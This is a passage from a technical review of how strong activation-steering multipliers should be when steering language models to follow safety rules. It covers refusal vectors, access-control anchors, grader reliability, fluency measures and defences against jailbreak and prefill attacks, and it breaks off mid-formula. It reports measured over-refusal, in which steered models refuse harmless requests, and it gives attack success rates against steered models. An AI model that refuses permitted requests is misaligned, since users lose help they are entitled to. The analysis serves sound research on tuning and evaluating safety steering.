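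Their control experiment suggests that these multipliers were already high. Steering with a random feature cut the 4B model's refusals of unsafe XSTest requests from 69% to 2%, whereas Raj's random vectors hardly changed the target behaviours. Steering with the refusal feature therefore probably also caused considerable general disruption, which counteracted the feature's effect on refusal even at the multiplier where that effect peaked.

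### Over-refusal catches up quickly

The sweeps in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used difference-of-means vectors and a trained classifier, also called WildGuard, to decide what counted as a refusal. These are the results for a vector built from safety refusals:

| Model | α | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 95% | 25% |
| | 30 | 97% | 59% |
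| | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 44% | 26% |
| | 0.5 | 49% | 29% |
| | 1 | 58% | 31% |
| | 2.5 | 99% | 100% |

Raising α from 10 to 60 in Gemma increased refusal of harmful requests by 5 points and refusal of harmless ones by 74. The theory predicts roughly this result when both kinds of request move along the same curve and the harmful ones start further up. In Llama, α = 1 raised adherence by 14 points and over-refusal by 5, a respectable tradeoff, but at α = 2.5 the model refused everything. Any usable range lies below 2.5, but where it ends is unknown because the sweep did not test values between 1 and 2.5.

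Gemma's refusal rates should both be 50% at α = 0, because the researchers built the test set from equal numbers of requests that the unsteered model had refused and answered. If they were, a small push towards refusal would have halved the refusals of harmless requests, which would be strange. Llama was also supposed to start at 50%, but its measured rates at α = 0 were 44% and 26%. Gemma's true starting point was probably below 50% too, in which case we can't tell how much of the 95% at α = 10 came from steering. Since 10 was the smallest multiplier in that sweep, the best setting may well be lower.

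A multiplier that suits one refusal vector can be far too large for another. At α = 30, all 11 of the study's vectors made Gemma refuse between 91% and 99% of harmful requests, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. The vector from refusals to give professional advice caused the most over-refusal, while vectors from requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities were among those that caused the least. All the vectors had the same length, so differences in scale don't explain the range. The paper's finding that the vectors behave almost identically comes mainly from α = 100, where the model refuses nearly every request.

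*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal vectors increased refusals most in a Llama model, moderately in a Qwen model and least in a Gemma model.

### An access rule

Few sweeps have tested any safety rule other than refusal. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a company assistant whose users work in human resources, finance, legal, sales or research. The right answer to a question depends on who asks it, and a blanket refusal is usually wrong.

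Their method does not add a fixed vector. For each department, they average the activations on example questions asked with that department's permissions, and they call this average c the department's anchor. The steering step is

h ← h + α(c − h) − β × (the sum of cⱼ − h over the departments the user may not see)

The attraction strength α is the fraction of the distance to the user's own anchor that the activation moves, and β sets how strongly it moves away from the other anchors. With α = 1 and no repulsion, the anchor replaces the activation and erases everything the question contributed at that point. An α of 0.6 here is not comparable to an α of 0.6 in the Qwen3 sweep.

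Zhang and colleagues measured violations by how often restricted terms appeared in the output. They used another language model to judge whether replies satisfied the request within the user's permissions and to score their fluency.

| α | Violation rate | In-scope satisfaction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.880 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.810 | 0.840 |
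| 0.6 | 0.013 | 0.905 | 0.820 |
| 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.780 | 0.730 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | 0.013 | 0.730 | 0.750 |

They conclude that attraction above 0.6 damages fluency and make 0.6 the default. Fluency does drop above 0.6, but only to about its level without attraction. The fall in satisfaction from 0.905 to 0.730 is larger and matters more, because authorised staff get worse answers to questions they are entitled to ask, which is the access-rule version of over-refusal.

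The violation rate barely changes with α, and it is the same at α = 0 as at the default, so this sweep gives no evidence that attraction enforces the rule. The complete system did better than a plain prompt on Llama 3 8B, lowering the violation rate from 0.025 to 0.007 and the success rate of attacks that impersonate another role from 90% to 9%. But the system also refuses whenever an activation lies too far from the user's anchor, regardless of α, and that check may account for much of the improvement.

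Repulsion added little. Zhang and colleagues tried eleven values of β from 0 to 0.10, and the violation rate varied between 0.013 and 0.062 with no trend. At their chosen β = 0.02, the rate was 0.020, the same as with no repulsion.

### Why refusal falls when theory says it should level off

In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve and stays high, but refusal in the Qwen3 models followed an inverted U. Much of this conflict arises because the two curves measure different things.

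The theorem concerns the probability that the next token belongs to the target concept, but He and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains at least one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In the earlier three-token example, strong steering gave nearly all the probability to "cannot". A model that writes "cannot cannot cannot" has reached the top of the S-curve, but its reply contains none of the twelve phrases, so the grader counts it as compliance.

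Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured this problem directly. They also steered refusal with autoencoder features and graded replies by keywords, and compared their grader with an independent judge on 160 replies. The keyword grader wrongly counted one reply as a refusal but missed 34 of the 80 refusals. Some of the missed refusals were polite but unusually worded, such as a reply that called the request a harmful stereotype without adding "I cannot". Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at α = 10 and 50% at α = 20, where many replies had degenerated into repetition. Half the replies at each strength were refusals, so a grader that never detected any refusal would also have scored 50%.

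The Gemma sweep fits this explanation, since the WildGuard classifier recorded no decline up to α = 100. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two studies also used different models and vectors, and α = 100 may not have been enough to break Gemma's text. The decline can also occur with a better grader. When the same researchers steered Llama with autoencoder features and graded the responses with the classifier, one vector's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97% to 77% between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2, while its refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at 95% or above.

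Part of the decline is also real. The theorem describes a model with no layers after the steering point. In a full transformer, extreme steering can make full stops or dashes the most probable tokens, and a model that produces a page of dashes is no longer refusing in any useful sense. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used judges that look for a trait instead of stock phrases and also found an inverted U across 50 behaviours, while coherence fell steadily towards zero.

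The choice of grader can therefore reverse the verdict on a high multiplier. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and gets gibberish, a keyword grader counts the reply as a failure of the rule, while a judge that checks for harmful content counts it as a success. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses such a judge, Llama Guard 2, for harmful prompts because a steered reply can be safe without containing a refusal phrase. That choice is sensible, but the attack success rate can then stay low at multipliers where the model has become useless. On harmless prompts, the keyword grader counts gibberish as a proper answer, so if over-refusal falls at a very high α, the model has probably broken down rather than become more selective.

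Graders also disagree about coherent text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the WildGuard classifier with three human annotators on replies to 450 XSTest prompts. Where the humans all agreed, the classifier matched them 96% of the time and phrase matching 90%. The humans disagreed about roughly one reply in nine. In one such case, the user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and the classifier called this a refusal. A few percentage points of measured over-refusal may therefore be clarifying questions.

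### Does a larger model tolerate larger multipliers?

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 with CAA vectors, sweeping α from −10 to 10. They stopped at 10 because the models wrote gibberish beyond it. They tested behaviours including honesty, corrigibility and power-seeking, but not refusal, and scored the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Positive steering increased the share of answers showing the target behaviour only up to α = 2 in the smaller model and α = 6 in the larger one. Above those values, the share fell below its unsteered level.

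The two curves peaked at about the same height, and Hao and colleagues describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched copy of the 8B one. They attribute the wider range to the more robust representations that larger models learn. But the curve would stretch in the same way if the 70B model's residual stream were about three times as long, relative to its steering vectors, as the 8B model's, because α = 6 in the 70B model would then be the same relative strength η as α = 2 in the 8B model. Hao and colleagues did not convert their multipliers to relative strength, and they list the ratio of the two lengths as a question for future work. Until someone plots both curves against η, the wider range is useful for setting α in Llama 3 70B but is weak evidence that larger models have more robust representations.

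Even this range applied only to questions like those used to build the vectors. Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 questions meant to resemble what users ask in practice, half of them open-ended. On these, steering had no clear effect on the target behaviours at any multiplier, though large multipliers still made the text less coherent. A developer who sweeps α on multiple-choice questions could therefore find a range that seems to work well but has no clear effect in conversation.

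### Predicting the smallest multiplier that works

Sweeps are slow when there are hundreds of candidate vectors, so Khan and colleagues tried to predict the lower end of the range without running the model. For each autoencoder feature, they defined the minimum effective multiplier α* as the smallest tested α that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least ten percentage points. They tested values from 0.25 to 20. In Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, 88 of 100 features reached the threshold, nearly all at α = 2, 3 or 5.

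Their best predictor was how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, which they measured as the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest feature directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 5 along one is also a push of 2 along the other. Steering a feature surrounded by other refusal-related features therefore pushes along their directions too, so it needs a smaller multiplier. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the rank correlation between crowding and α* was −0.55, where −1 would mean that a more crowded feature always had a lower α*. Features that steered easily also had neighbours about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that didn't, which supports this explanation.

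Ranking features by crowding helps with choosing which to try first, but not with setting α. A regression on the same Gemma 9B data explained only 2.5% of the variation in the logarithm of α* on held-out features, partly because the grid was coarse. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at −0.19 and −0.22 in the two layers tested, and in Qwen3-8B it vanished among the features that reached the threshold. Because the keyword grader missed some refusals, the true values of α* are probably somewhat lower than the measured ones.

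A vector with a low α* can be less useful than one with a higher α* if its side effects also start early. For example, a vector that works at α = 2 but makes the model refuse recipe requests at α = 2.5 is less useful than one that works from 5 to 10. Khan and colleagues did not measure over-refusal or other side effects, but they note that features in crowded neighbourhoods may cause more of them, since such features work partly by activating their neighbours.

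### What an average curve hides

All these curves are averages over many prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine the effect on individual inputs closely. They built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets and applied each at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For every question, they recorded the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and fitted a straight line to this difference against the multiplier α. A positive slope means steering works as intended on that question. Every dataset contained questions with negative slopes, and in several, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

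Suppose that for each unit increase in α, the score rises by 2 on 60% of questions and falls by 1 on the other 40%. The average score then rises by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 per unit, which looks like a good result but doesn't match the change on any individual question.

The same thing could happen with refusal. In the Qwen3 sweep, steering raised the 1.7B model's refusals on the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts from 119 to 152. The model may have refused 33 more prompts and lost none, or it may have refused 50 more and begun answering 17 that it used to refuse. The average is the same in both cases, but the second introduces 17 new failures, and an attacker needs only one. Counting the prompts that changed in each direction would show which happened, without running the model again.

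Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced both in the examples. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be a cause. Tan and colleagues typically had about 400, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that for most datasets about 150 already give nearly the same direction as 500. A larger multiplier would not fix the problem, because it pushes the questions with negative slopes further in the wrong direction.

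## Measurements of the cost in fluency

Strong steering damages text mainly by making the model repeat itself, and repetitive text can score well on perplexity, the usual measure of fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared a judge model's fluency scores with several measures that take little compute. Perplexity did not correlate with the judge's scores, while the proportion of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81.

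### What each measure detects and misses

The judge was OLMo 2 32B, an open model that scored each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for the presence of the target concept and for following the prompt. To check its scores, the researchers scored 1,200 texts without knowing which method had produced each one. Their fluency scores matched the judge's on about 85% of the texts and differed by two points on about 1%. Scores for following the prompt matched on only 69%, mostly because the judge was more lenient. It often gave full marks to a reply that merely elaborated on the prompt, such as a definition of "belief" in response to "Explain a belief".

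An inappropriate reply can still get a high fluency score. Macocco and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore relevance when scoring fluency, so Gemma's warning about the dangers of yoga would probably have scored 2.

They computed perplexity by running each steered text through a separate model. They also computed the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The perplexities below come from their examples, and the ratios come from counting the words.

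| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 3/18 = 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.2 | 14/24 = 0.58 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

The worst text here has the lowest perplexity, although lower perplexity is supposed to indicate better text. After "carrots are carrot" has appeared twice, the third occurrence is easy to predict. The question about the sound of a carrot is grammatical, but it scores higher because it is unexpected and too short for the context to make its words easier to predict.

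The correlation of zero was calculated from 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method. Fine-tuned models weakened the correlation by writing fluent but unusual prose with high perplexity, so perplexity could still track the damage from a single method as α increases. The type-token ratio did well partly because most of the bad texts were repetitive, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage.

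Perplexity can also measure how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote, such as the Wikipedia passages that Aparin and Gaintseva use. A model can't improve this score by repeating itself, but the score doesn't show what the model writes when it answers a user. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead measures how probable a steered reply is under the unsteered model when a prompt asks that model for the desired behaviour. The prompt reduces the penalty for changes that the developer wanted.

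In the same paper, steering models towards compassion with one method increased the average reply length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at α = 4 and above. Longer texts tend to have a lower type-token ratio because common words such as "the" recur more often. A fair comparison therefore needs texts of similar length, and Macocco and colleagues capped theirs at 100 tokens.

None of these measures detects rigidity in a refusal rule. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has a type-token ratio of 1, low perplexity and perfect grammar, even as a reply to a request for a pancake recipe. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Macocco and colleagues measured monotony as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the replies, so a model that gave every user the same refusal would score 1. But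 replies also become more similar when steering works as intended, since texts about carrots resemble each other. For a refusal rule, the measure is most useful on varied harmless requests, where the replies should differ.

Comparing the embedding of each reply with that of its prompt is less suitable for refusals. When prompted with "Tell a secret", an unsteered Qwen3-8B replied that it had no secrets to share. Such replies don't follow the prompt, but they score high on similarity because they repeat its words. A refusal that restates the user's request would also score high for this reason.

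### Injecting concepts into eight models

Macocco and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. The 60 target concepts were everyday topics such as carrots, golf and the colour blue. For each concept, every model produced 1,000 texts from prompts such as "Describe a place", and the judge checked whether the concept appeared.

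They tested the steering methods CAA, ITI and Linear AcT. Their version of CAA added the vectors to the attention outputs of every layer instead of to the residual stream at one layer. ITI trains a classifier to separate activations with and without the concept, then pushes activations along the direction the classifier finds. Linear AcT learns a linear map that moves the activations of ordinary text towards those of text about the concept. For comparison, they either put a sentence such as "You are an expert of carrots" in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on 400 sentences about the concept.

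In base models, whenever steering reliably introduced the concept, fluency and prompt-following fell sharply. CAA had the best balance between introducing the concept, fluency and prompt-following. Much of the decline came from repetition. For example, when SmolLM3 was steered towards carrots with Linear AcT, it repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concepts more reliably than steering did and produced more fluent text.

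In instruction-tuned models, steering barely increased the presence of the concept. The models stayed fluent and followed their prompts, and most of their texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering, which would make it harder to enforce safety rules by steering in public chatbots, since these are instruction-tuned.

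However, an α that is too small would produce the same results. Macocco and colleagues report only one setting for each method and model, and they recommend a sweep. Arditi and colleagues used a single vector to make 13 chat models refuse harmless requests. Refusal may be easier to induce because chat models have already learned to refuse, while their training doesn't encourage them to mention carrots in a story. Macocco and colleagues' experiment shows that a setting that works on a base model can fail on its instruction-tuned version, but it doesn't show that a larger multiplier would also fail.

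The same problem affects their finding that steering becomes less effective as models grow. In Hao and colleagues' earlier sweep of Llama 3, the 70B model needed a larger α than the 8B model to reach about the same peak. A test at a single α would have made the larger model look resistant to steering.

### Rules that forbid and rules that require

The ranking of the methods reversed when the aim was to remove toxic language. Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to provoke it and scored how well the replies avoided it. All three steering methods did better than prompting and fine-tuning, often by a large margin. Steering also had some effect on the instruction-tuned models.

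This suggests that steering may suit rules that forbid content better than rules that require it. A model can obey "don't use abusive language" in many ways, so a rough push away from abuse may be enough. A rule such as "tell the user which drugs interact with this one" requires particular content in a particular place, and a constant push towards a topic is a poor way to produce it. Refusal shares features of both kinds of rule, since it is meant to keep dangerous information out of the reply but usually takes the form of a specific kind of sentence.

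The evidence for this distinction is fairly thin. Toxicity was the only thing the researchers tried to remove, and it also differs from carrots in being a matter of tone, which can affect every sentence, rather than a specific topic. Steering might be better at changing tone than topic. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Steering two models to add fear or sadness to their text beat a carefully written prompt in three of the four combinations of model and emotion. If tone is what matters, steering may be no better at keeping one employee's salary out of a reply than at adding a mention of carrots.

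The toxicity scores may also overstate how well steering works. The judge was supposed to ignore coherence when it scored toxicity, so a string of meaningless words would get the best possible score. The fluency results come from the injection experiments, and the judge's safety training often prevented it from scoring how well replies followed the toxic prompts. It is therefore unclear how many of the non-toxic replies were also useful.

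### False but fluent summaries

Fluency measures can also miss false statements. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Factual errors are easier to find in summaries because readers can compare them with the source. The researchers built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, and varied the multiplier from −5 to 5.

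Quality fell substantially in every model at strengths above about 2 in either direction. According to Braun and colleagues, the model first invents facts that fit the steering direction, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with it. One article described criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights through Ukrainian airspace. When the researchers steered Llama 3.2 1B towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, its summary included the fluent but false statement that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The yoga refusal is a similar failure.

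In a test of steering towards simpler language, a judge model scored 250 summaries at each steering strength. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the proportion of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, which falls as text becomes repetitive.

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to source | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
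| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Here a strength of 0.5 achieves the full gain in simplicity with almost no loss of fluency. Higher strengths reduce fluency without making the summaries any simpler, and by a strength of 2 simplicity is falling too. Someone who looked only at simplicity might choose 1.5, which ties for the highest score, and lose nearly a third of the fluency.

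In the table, fluency falls earlier and further than faithfulness, which doesn't quite fit the two-stage account. Braun and colleagues note that steering for readability leads to fewer invented facts than steering for sentiment, so which falls first may depend on the behaviour being steered. The fall in distinct word pairs between multipliers of 0 and 1 is probably harmless, because simple writing reuses common words.

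Toxicity had the worst trade-off between steering effect and text quality. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made summaries more toxic only at strengths of about 2 and above, but text quality had already dropped at strengths just above 1. The model often produced loops of abusive words instead of a toxic summary. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector had to overcome. A vector that steers towards refusal acts in the same direction as that training, so it may reduce fluency less than the toxicity results suggest.

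Adding a prompt can reduce the steering strength needed. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to change sentiment clearly, but 0.5 was enough with a prompt asking for the same sentiment. The combination had the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths, though at strengths above 1 it damaged the text more than steering alone did.

### An early estimate of the damage

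Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, were among the first to measure how steering for safety affects ordinary conversation. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from harmful answers and tested it on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as coding, mathematics and role-play. GPT-4 scored the replies out of 10. At the strongest setting, steering lowered the score by 1.86 points. A footnote in the paper roughly equates a one-point loss with halving the computing power used to train the model, which suggests the damage was serious.

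Their remedy, KL-then-steer, trains the model to tolerate steering before anyone uses it:

1. Build many steering vectors from sentences about concepts such as crime or anger, contrasted with neutral ones such as tennis.
2. At each training step, choose one of these vectors, multiply it by a random number within a set range and add it to the model's activations while the model processes an ordinary question. Leave some batches unsteered.
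3. Adjust the weights so that the steered model's next-token probabilities move closer to those of the original, unsteered model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two.
4. After training, add the safety vector as usual.

Stickland and colleagues argue that this training can remove the damage without removing the safety effect, because the training questions are ordinary ones and jailbreaks look very different. They tested two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker disguises a harmful request, and in a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and has the model continue it.

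| Model | Strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Retrained | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Retrained | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a setting of 0.75, the retrained model resisted both attacks as well as the original and regained half a point of the 1.86 lost to steering. For jailbreaks, 0.5 looks better, since it protected the model almost as well and lowered the original unsteered score by only 0.1 points. But it did little against prefill attacks, 88% of which still succeeded. Retraining also changes the model's weights, which ordinary steering avoids.

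A low MT-Bench score can reflect either broken text or over-refusal. When a prompt told the unsteered model to be cautious, its score fell to 3.54, and Stickland and colleagues found that it was refusing too many harmless questions. The jailbreak grader had instructions to count nonsense as harmless, so some of the apparent safety at a multiplier of 0.75 may have come from replies that made no sense.

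### Rescaling and clamping

The common repairs change the activation immediately after adding the vector. Rescaling, also called norm preservation, restores its original length:

h̃ = h + αv

h′ = h̃ × (length of h) / (length of h̃)

Suppose the residual vector has length 40 and the added vector has length 16 and is perpendicular to it. The sum has length √(40² + 16²) ≈ 43.1, so rescaling it to length 40 multiplies it by 40/43.1 ≈ 0.93. Rescaling doesn't change the angle between the old and new vectors, which is about 22 degrees.

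Aparin and Gaintseva compared CAA with and without rescaling in seven models and got very similar results. This makes sense because later layers normalise the residual stream before using it, so the first attention step after the steered layer receives the same input either way. Rescaling only changes how much the outputs of later layers count relative to the rest of the stream.

At high steering strengths, keeping the residual vector's original length can reduce fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each residual vector until its cosine with the steering vector was 0.7, then varied its length. Making the vector 20% longer than the original lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the original length, and changed scores for the target behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that the extra length leaves room for information besides the steered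 concept. Another possibility is that later layers respond badly to the unfamiliar direction, and a longer vector dilutes their response. The best length may be greater still, because 20% was the largest increase they tried.

Clamping limits how far the activation extends in the steering direction. If v has length 1, the software:

1. computes the projection s = h̃ · v, which is the extent of the steered activation along v;
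2. replaces s with the nearest value ŝ inside a permitted range;
3. adds (ŝ − s)v to the activation, which changes its extent along v and nothing else.

With α = 35 and a permitted range of 0 to 40, a token that starts at 2 along v ends at 37, and the clamp does not change it. A token that starts at 12 would reach 47, so the clamp reduces it to 40. Clamping therefore shifts tokens less when they already show the behaviour strongly.

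Eshraghi and colleagues used both repairs together with a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose words it has already written. When they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity, the three together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two-thirds. They didn't test each repair separately, but rescaling helped little in Aparin and Gaintseva's work, so the clamp and the penalty probably account for most of the improvement.

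The repetition penalty also makes the improvement harder to interpret. It acts on the choice of words, not on the activations, so it can hide the most visible symptom of excessive steering. Eshraghi and colleagues maintain that the repairs don't weaken the steering, but a clamp does so whenever it takes effect. This comparison covered only perplexity and repetition, so a developer who adopts the repairs should measure rule adherence again.

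Researchers who steer with sparse autoencoders use a different kind of clamping, in which they set a feature to a chosen value instead of limiting it, so the developer still has to choose a strength. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, describes this method for Claude 3 Sonnet. Interesting effects usually required values above the feature's maximum in ordinary text, typically up to 10 times that maximum. At 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, reports that raising a feature only when it was below the target value made no significant difference.

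### Steering a random subset of tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues also tested whether the vector has to be present at every token. At each position, their method adds αv with probability p and otherwise does nothing. They chose α with every token steered, then kept it fixed as they lowered p. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens preserved more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, where larger numbers mean a stronger effect:

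| p | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction seen at p = 0.9, but only 43% of the increase in fear. Reducing toxicity again took less steering than adding an emotion. In the toxicity test, perplexity and repetition both rose with p, so steering fewer tokens produced more fluent text.

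Lowering α at every token might have worked as well as steering random tokens, or better. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the benefit of weak steering grows in proportion to α and the damage in proportion to α². Steering a random half of the tokens at α = 1 gives the same average push as steering all of them at α = 0.5, but the average damage is proportional to ½ × 1² = 0.5 in the first case and 0.5² = 0.25 in the second. This calculation applies only to small multipliers and ignores how steered tokens influence later ones. Still, it is a reason to compare random steering with a smaller constant α, whereas Eshraghi and colleagues compared it only with full steering at the original α. They also found that the best α rises as p falls, which would offset some of the reduction in damage.

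Random steering has another drawback for refusal rules. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply, and at p = 0.5 each of those words has a 50% chance of being generated without the vector. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried making one random choice per text, which steers either the whole opening or none of it. At p = 0.9, this version would leave one harmful request in ten without the vector's protection, and an attacker could send the same request again.

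## Choosing a fixed multiplier and testing it on held-out data

Most work on steering uses one multiplier for every request. Researchers usually choose it by steering at several values, reading or scoring the results, and keeping the value they like best. Panickssery and colleagues settled on their range this way. More careful methods define what counts as the best value, then test the chosen value on held-out questions.

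### Searching a grid

The best multiplier depends on the layer, so a thorough search tries every combination of the two. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters at 22 layers with α = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. That makes 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. Rebuilding the vector may require a new search. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors built from few examples worked best at low multipliers, while vectors built from many examples kept improving at higher ones. The average difference between positive and negative activations also shrank as the number of examples grew. This may partly explain the shift, since a shorter vector needs a larger α to reach the same relative strength.

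Hundia and colleagues avoid most of the runs by ranking the layers before they steer. At each layer they project the training activations onto the steering vector and compute

d′ = (distance between the means of the two groups) / (typical spread within a group)

A high d′ means that the two kinds of example barely overlap along the vector. Ranking the layers takes almost no extra computation because the activations were already collected to build the vector. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the improvement that the full search found. The ranking reduces only the number of layers to search, so a developer still has to try every multiplier at each remaining layer.

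Trying many settings on few questions also favours lucky ones. Hundia and colleagues used 50 validation questions per behaviour. On 50 questions, a setting that produces the target behaviour half the time will typically score about 7 percentage points too high or too low, and the best score among 110 settings is likely to be too high. They therefore report results on 50 other questions. With the sycophancy setting they chose using d′, Llama 3.1 8B gave the sycophantic answer on 82% of these test questions, compared with 86% without steering. That difference of two questions is too small to show that steering reduced sycophancy, but it does show that a setting can score well in validation and still fail to increase the target behaviour on new questions.

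Some studies separate choosing the multiplier from testing it less strictly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose each method's multiplier using the full evaluation set, which they acknowledge may make the chosen settings look somewhat too good. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tunes α on half of its sycophancy questions and then fixes it, although 12–15% of the test questions also contributed to the tuning.

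When prompts are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) divides 16 text openings into five groups, finds the strength that does best on four, and scores it only on the fifth. It repeats this for each group, so every opening is scored at a strength chosen without using that opening.

### Combined scores

To find the best point on a grid, the search needs a single number to maximise. Many researchers use the harmonic mean of three judge scores:

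H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where C measures how clearly the reply shows the target concept, I how well it follows the user's instruction, and F its fluency. If each score runs from 0 to 4, a reply with scores of 4, 4 and 1 has an ordinary mean of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. A zero on any of the three makes H zero, so a model can't win by repeating the right word.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to concepts at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the model must express autonomy at the broadest level, express it through self-directed choice at the middle level, and include the word "self-authored" at the narrowest. As the multiplier increased in Qwen2.5 7B, concept scores tended to rise, but beyond some point instruction following and fluency fell, so H peaked at moderate strengths. The pattern was clearest for the broad concepts.

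Difference-of-means steering hardly worked at the narrowest level, exact words. In Gemma 2 9B, its average H was 0.07 for exact words, compared with 2.76 for broad concepts. The search still returned a multiplier for each word, usually α = 1, the smallest value chosen for any of them. Reporting the best multiplier is therefore of little use without also reporting how well it worked.

For the broad concepts, the chosen multipliers in Gemma ranged from 3 to 8. Concepts probably need different steering strengths, but Xu and colleagues had only five validation questions per concept, so some of this variation is likely due to chance. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also chooses α separately for each concept, because its researchers did not expect one value to suit them all.

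The harmonic mean is a poor fit for refusal rules. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model declines, a judge that checks whether the reply obeys the instruction may give it I = 0, which makes H = 0 even though the refusal is correct. One way to avoid this is to measure adherence on harmful requests and instruction following on harmless ones. The harmonic mean also weights the three scores equally, so a reply that follows the rule imperfectly (3, 4, 4) gets the same H of 3.6 as one that follows it fully in slightly awkward prose (4, 4, 3), though few developers of a safety rule would consider the two equally bad.

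### A formula based on the length of the residual stream

The informal forum experiment on calibration sets α by a formula. With a steering vector of length 1, the multiplier at each layer is

α = k × (average length of the residual stream at that layer) / √d

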